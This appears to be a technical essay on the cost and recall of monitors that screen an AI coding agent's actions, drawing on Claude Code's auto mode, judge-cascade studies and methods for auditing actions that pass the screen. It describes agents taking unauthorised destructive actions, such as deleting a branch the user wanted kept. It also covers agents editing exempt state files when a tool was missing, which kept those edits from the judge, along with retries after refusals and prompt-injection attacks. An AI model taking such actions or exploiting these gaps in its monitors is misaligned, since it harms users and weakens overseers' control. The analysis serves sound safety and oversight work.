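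The engineer concluded that an evaluator is worth its cost when a task is beyond what the builder can do reliably alone. That was true of much of the build with Opus 4.5, but with Opus 4.6 the evaluator was unnecessary for some tasks and still helped with the hardest parts. His reasoning concerns mistakes caused by a lack of ability, which become rarer as models improve. It applies less well to the branch deletion, where the agent could do what the programmer wanted but guessed wrongly what that was.

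## Screening everything cheaply and judging only what is flagged

Most of what an agent does is harmless, so a judge that reasons about every action spends most of its effort on actions that need none. In the branch agent's 50 turns, perhaps one command deserves an argument. A designer can put cheaper checks in front of the judge, in four steps:

1. Fixed rules exempt actions that can do little harm, such as reading a file.
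2. A cheap screen reads every other action and either passes it or flags it.
3. A costlier judge decides about the flagged actions.
4. A person sees what is left, such as an action that the agent keeps attempting after refusals.

The cost of each action that isn't exempt is:

Average cost = screen's cost + flagged share × judge's cost

If the screen costs a tenth as much as the judge, this is cheaper than sending everything to the judge unless the screen flags more than 90% of actions. The price of the saving is recall, because a harmful action has to get through every step to be caught:

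Overall recall = share of harmful actions not exempted × screen's recall × judge's recall on harmful actions that the screen flagged

Among the actions that reach the screen, the overall false positive rate is also a product, the screen's rate times the judge's rate on the harmless actions it receives. Each added step can therefore only remove false alarms and add misses. Running two judges and investigating when either one flags an action has the opposite effect.

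### Auto mode's two stages

Claude Code's auto mode follows this plan. It exempts tools that can't change anything, and edits to files inside the project folder, which the user can review through version control. It also applies the user's narrow rules allowing particular commands, but sets aside rules broad enough to let the agent run any code. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands, and many of those rules amounted to allowing all of them.

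Everything else goes to the screen, including shell commands, web requests and work handed to other agents. The screen answers with a single token, block or allow, and its instructions tell it to err on the side of blocking. If it answers "block", the same model reads the same text again, this time with instructions to reason carefully before deciding. Anthropic measured the screen alone and the two stages together:

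| Test set | Error | Screen alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary tool calls | Harmless actions stopped | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions beyond what the user authorised | Harmful actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Harmful actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The screen flags 93.4% of the real unauthorised actions and the two stages together catch 83%, so the second stage catches about 89% (0.83 ÷ 0.934) of the unauthorised actions that reach it. The screen also flags 8.5% of harmless actions and the two stages together block 0.4%, so the second stage wrongly blocks about 5% (0.4 ÷ 8.5) of the harmless actions that reach it. The next table follows 10,000 harmless and ten harmful actions through both stages, so about one action in 1,000 is harmful.

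| Step | Harmless actions | Harmful actions | Harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screened | 10,000 | 10 | 0.1% |
| Flagged and judged | 850 | 9.3 | 1.1% |
| Blocked | 40 | 8.3 | 17% |

As in the earlier estimate, only about one block in six is correct, and that share depends far more on how common harm is than on the judge. If one action in 100 were harmful, about two thirds of the blocks would be correct. If one in 10,000 were harmful, about 2% would be.

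Without the second stage, a run with 50 checked actions would have about four wrong blocks. But the second stage also causes more of the misses than the screen does, accounting for 10.4 of the 17 percentage points, while the screen accounts for 6.6. This fits Anthropic's finding that most misses came from a mistake about the user's consent.

The 95% interval for the 17% miss rate, from 9% to 30%, accounts only for the small sample of 52 cases. Anthropic took these cases from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later, so the test excluded harmful actions that nobody noticed. If the judge tends to overlook the same things as people, the true miss rate is higher.

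Most blocks never reach a person. The agent receives the refusal with an instruction to look for a safer path and not to work around the block, so a false alarm usually leads to just one retry. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the program hands over to the user, or stops the run if no user is present. The limit matters because retries lower recall. If an agent tried three versions of the same harmful action, and the judge had an independent 17% chance of missing each one, the chance that at least one would succeed is 43%. Real misses are unlikely to be independent, but the agent learns from each refusal what the judge objected to.

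### Why the second stage costs little

The prompts for the two stages differ only in the final instruction. When the screen flags an action, the provider has just processed nearly all of the second-stage prompt, and charges the cached rate for that part.

Suppose the judge's input late in the branch run is 20,000 tokens, of which 400 are new since the previous check. Cached input costs a tenth of the full input price, output costs five times the full input price, and a reasoned verdict takes 500 tokens. Measured in full-price input tokens, the screen costs 2,360 per action (400 for the new text and 1,960 for the cached text), ignoring its one token of output. The second stage costs 4,500 (2,000 for the input, which is now all cached, and 2,500 for the verdict), but it runs only on the 8.6% of actions that the screen flags.

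| Design | Average cost per action |
|---|---|
| One judge that reasons about every action | 4,860 |
| Screen, then the same model reusing the cache | 2,750 |
| Screen, then an equally priced judge that can't use the cache | 4,300 |
| Screen at a fortieth of the price, then a judge that can't use the cache | 2,000 |

Without the cache, most of the saving disappears. The last row shows why a designer might still screen with a different, much cheaper model at prices like those of Haiku 5.5 and Opus 5.5, but it assumes that the cheaper model screens equally well. Screening saves more when the reasoning is longer. If each verdict took 2,000 tokens instead of 500, the design that reuses the cache would cost just over a quarter as much as reasoning about every action.

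### Anthropic's case for making auto mode the default

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, and stopped charging those users for the judge's tokens. The alternative was to have a person approve each action. Users approve 97% of these requests. Most requests are harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they do object when they are paying attention.

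The most direct comparison comes from the paid testers mentioned earlier, who worked in a prepared environment and knew that somebody was evaluating them, but not on what. Of the 1,053 dangerous commands, one per tester, they refused 143 (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). From the figures that Anthropic gives, the overlap works out as follows:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
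|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

A person who also reviewed everything auto mode allowed would have caught only six of the 116 commands it missed (5%), less than half the testers' overall rate. The commands the judge missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

The testers probably did worse than real users would, because the session's sponsor paid them to finish tasks and none of their own code was at risk. The 89% is also weak evidence about ambiguous cases such as the branch deletion. The post gives no false alarm rates for either side, so readers can't weigh detections against false alarms.

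Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so if auto mode sessions were flagged more often for trivial reasons, their share of serious harm would be lower even if auto mode were no safer.

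Trajectory Labs, an outside tester, ran 720 planted-instruction attacks against each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. This is weak evidence that the judge helps, because the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09% even with no permission checks. OpenAI's Codex provides better evidence that a reviewer can help, since the same attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol with full access and 5.83% with the automatic reviewer.

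False alarms can easily be mistaken for protection, as one of the customer reports shows. About 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll company, have included a refusal, which the post cites as evidence that the judge is useful. At a false positive rate of 0.4%, about 10% of harmless sessions would also include a refusal if the judge checked 26 actions in each.

### Harmful actions that no model judged

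The exemptions also lower recall, but Anthropic's 17% doesn't measure by how much. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an early version of auto mode on 128 requests for server and deployment work. Each request made the user's aim clear but left the permitted targets, the possible damage or the level of risk unclear. The agents took 253 actions that changed something, and the researchers labelled each one as safe or dangerous.

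Auto mode let through about four in five of the dangerous actions and blocked the remaining 19%. The judge examined and wrongly allowed about 45% of all the dangerous actions, a figure calculated from the published rates. Another 36% or so never reached the judge because the agent had made the change by editing a file inside the project folder. The problem was worst when the task was to clean up leftover files and resources. If the command-line tool that the agent expected to use was missing, it instead edited the file that recorded the system's state, and that edit was exempt from the judge's review.

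Even if the judge had made no mistakes, auto mode would still have missed more than a third of the dangerous actions in this test, because those actions were exempt from judging. Exempting edits is reasonable when the folder contains only source code, which version control can restore, but unsafe when a file there controls a live system. A designer could exempt edits based on what the file does instead of where it is.

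The judge's verdicts were also poor on this material. Among the 160 actions that reached it, the judge blocked about 30% of the dangerous ones and 32% of the safe ones, so a block didn't indicate danger as the researchers had defined it. They chose ambiguous requests, and the judge may have drawn the line between permitted and forbidden actions differently. Ji and colleagues describe the result as a stress test that doesn't contradict the 17%. Anthropic has since given the judge more context, but there is no published repeat of this test.

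### When both judges make the same mistakes

In auto mode, only flagged cases get a second look. Other systems, called cascades, accept the cheap judge's verdict, good or bad, whenever the judge is confident, and send uncertain cases to a stronger judge. The cheap judge can be a decision model, which returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compares two decision models (Jev and Perplexity's Decider) with three inexpensive language models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash). All five graded the same 5,003 pairs of a piece of work and a criterion, in nine sets with human labels. The language models cost 16 to 357 times as much as the decision models.

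The researchers then used the recorded verdicts to calculate how cascades would have performed. To avoid overstating the results, they set the thresholds on half of the material and scored the other half. In the next table, the cost column describes a cascade tuned to match the best language model. The accuracy column compares the most accurate cascade available with the best single judge of either kind. Jev comes first in both cascades.

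| Material | Cost, as a share of the best language model's | Accuracy against the best single judge, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry answers | 6.6% | −1.0 |
| Health chatbot replies | 15.6% | +1.5 |
| Learners' essays | 99.8% | −0.1 |
| Single dialogue turns | 45.5% | −7.3 |
| Whole dialogues | 77.9% | −0.9 |
| Assistant replies | 35.6% | −0.9 |
| Long answers to questions | 39.0% | +0.6 |
| Dialogue replies about topics | 47.5% | −0.7 |
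| Dialogue replies in character | 31.3% | +0.8 |

The cascades saved more than half the cost on seven of the nine sets, but were less accurate than the best single judge on six. The 7.3-point loss, on single dialogue turns, arose because the cascades used Jev to choose between labels. Jev was more accurate than every cascade when asked for a score on a scale instead.

Elsewhere, accuracy hardly rose because the judges made the same mistakes. A cascade and its stronger judge give identical verdicts on everything the cheap judge passes on, so those items cancel:

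Cascade's accuracy − stronger judge's accuracy = share kept × (cheap judge's accuracy on kept items − stronger judge's accuracy on kept items)

In the best cascade on the health replies, Jev kept 270 of the 406 items and passed the other 136 to Gemini. Among the items Jev kept, it was right and Gemini wrong on 18, and Gemini was right and Jev wrong on 10. The cascade therefore got eight more items right than Gemini alone, a gain of 2.0 points, but a difference of 18 to 10 could easily be chance. Gemini did much better than Jev on the other 136 items, which makes the cascade more accurate than Jev alone but can't make it more accurate than Gemini alone, since both use Gemini's verdicts on those items.

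To gain more, the cascade would need cases where Jev is confident and right but the stronger judge is wrong, and these were rare. The researchers took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of the seven sets graded on scales and found that the language models repeated 96.0% of them. If the models' errors had been independent of Jev's, they would have repeated about half. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated 94.8%. Some of these shared errors may not be real errors, because where several people had rated the work, most of Jev's confident mistakes were on items that the raters disagreed about.

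Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, obtained a better result with a much stronger second judge, GPT-6 Astra. They fixed the threshold in advance, then tested the cascade on 1,610 pairs of answers. It passed 31% of the pairs to GPT-6 and was right 93.4% of the time, compared with 92.5% for GPT-6 alone, at 41% of the cost of using GPT-6 for every pair. Most of the pairs were ordinary comparisons of chatbot answers, on which Jev alone was as accurate as GPT-6. On the 270 pairs that tested difficult reasoning, knowledge and code, the cascade passed 65% to GPT-6, saved only a third of the cost and scored 0.7 points lower than GPT-6 alone.

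Despite their different headline results, the two studies agree that a cascade saves a lot when the cheap judge can judge from the text alone, and much less when judging requires working out the answer. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, when Jev's confidence was 0.9 or more, its error rate was 7.9% on pairs where the worse answer was written more elaborately and 1.5% on pairs where the better answer was. A screen for an agent's actions could have the same weakness if it reads the agent's explanations.

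Thresholds don't transfer reliably either. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the second judge, a threshold chosen on 96 pairs worked on ordinary comparisons but lost 4.8 points on difficult ones, which made up only 32 of the 96. Li and colleagues recommend labelling about 100 examples of each kind of work and choosing a threshold only if even a pessimistic estimate of the loss stays within two points. In their simulations, this reduced the risk of losing more than two points from about 45% to about 5%. When they applied the rule to two new sets of difficult pairs, the cascade matched GPT-6 exactly, but it sent 74% of the pairs to the second judge and saved only a quarter of the fee.

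### A screen close to guessing passes on almost everything

If a screen's scores are random, it is no more likely to flag harmful actions than harmless ones. Its recall then equals the share of actions it flags, so catching 95% of the harmful actions means flagging 95% of all actions. The designer pays for the screen and still pays to judge nearly every action.

The learners' essays in Rao and Callison-Burch's work are an example of this. Jev's confidence had an AUROC of 0.49 for telling its right verdicts from its wrong ones, which is no better than chance. The most accurate cascade passed 99.9% of the items to Gemini and cost 100.1% as much as using Gemini for everything. In Li and colleagues' tests, an older ranking model called PairRM was so weak that the rule for choosing a threshold sent every pair to GPT-6.

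A screen fails this safely only when the designer sets its threshold by measuring accuracy. If the threshold were set to meet a budget, such as by flagging 10% of actions, a random screen would stay cheap but miss 90% of the harm. The designer also has to measure accuracy separately for each kind of work. In Tian, Ding and colleagues' *PoQ-Judge* (2026), a small trained judge's scores correlated with the quality measure at 0.83 on question answering but only 0.20 on summaries, partly because the measure was poorly suited to summaries. Their cascade cut costs by up to 72.7%, with what they call a modest loss of quality.

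### Auditing what the screen lets through

Nobody re-examines the actions that the screen passes, so even a perfect second stage could not raise auto mode's recall above 93.4% on the 52 cases. Missed actions will never be identifiable from the system's normal records, which show blocks and false alarms but make a miss look the same as a harmless action.

People can remedy this by reading a random sample of the passed actions and scaling up the number of harmful ones they find, as described earlier for measuring a judge's recall. Reviewing only incidents that users complain about would repeat the flaw in the 52 cases.

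The harder question is how many to read. Often the reviewers will find nothing, and the result then gives only an upper limit. If a share r of the passed actions is harmful, the chance of finding none in m readings is (1 − r)ᵐ. Setting this to 5% gives:

m ≈ 3 ÷ r

Reading 3,000 passed actions and finding none harmful shows, with 95% confidence, that at most about one passed action in 1,000 is harmful. That bound is weak when harm is rare. Take a million actions at auto mode's rates, 1,000 of them harmful. The screen flags 934 of the harmful ones and passes about 914,000 actions in all. One in 1,000 of those would be 914 missed harmful actions, almost as many as the 934 flagged, so a clean sample of 3,000 shows only that the screen catches at least half of the harm.

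To show that the screen catches at least 90% of harmful actions, the reviewers would have to read about 26,400 passed actions and find no harmful ones. A screen as good as auto mode's would usually fail this test. It misses 66 harmful actions, and the sample would contain about two of them on average and none only about one time in seven.

Reviewers can find more by sampling where misses are concentrated:

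| Group, from a million actions | Size | Harmful actions in it | Readings per harmful action found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed by the screen | 914,000 | 66 | 13,900 |
| Flagged, then cleared by the second stage | 81,000 | 104 | 780 |
| Blocked | 4,800 | 830 | 6 |

The actions that the second stage cleared are the best place to start. Reading 2,400 of them should turn up about three harmful ones. That would imply about 100 in the whole group, though with only three finds the 95% interval runs from about 20 to 300. The designer estimates the misses in each group separately and adds them up, so the groups can be sampled at different rates. Exempted actions need their own sample because Ji and colleagues found over a third of the dangerous actions among them.

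A model can do most of the reading for the large group of actions that the screen passed. It should be a different model from the one that did the screening, preferably one that sees the tool results, and people should still read some of the actions it clears. Sending a random 26,400 of these actions to auto mode's second stage straight after the screen, while the text is still cached, would add only about 4% to the bill in the earlier cost example, and people would then read only what it flagged. But both stages are the same model reading the same text, so the second would probably repeat many of the screen's misses, and the audit would make the screen look better than it is.
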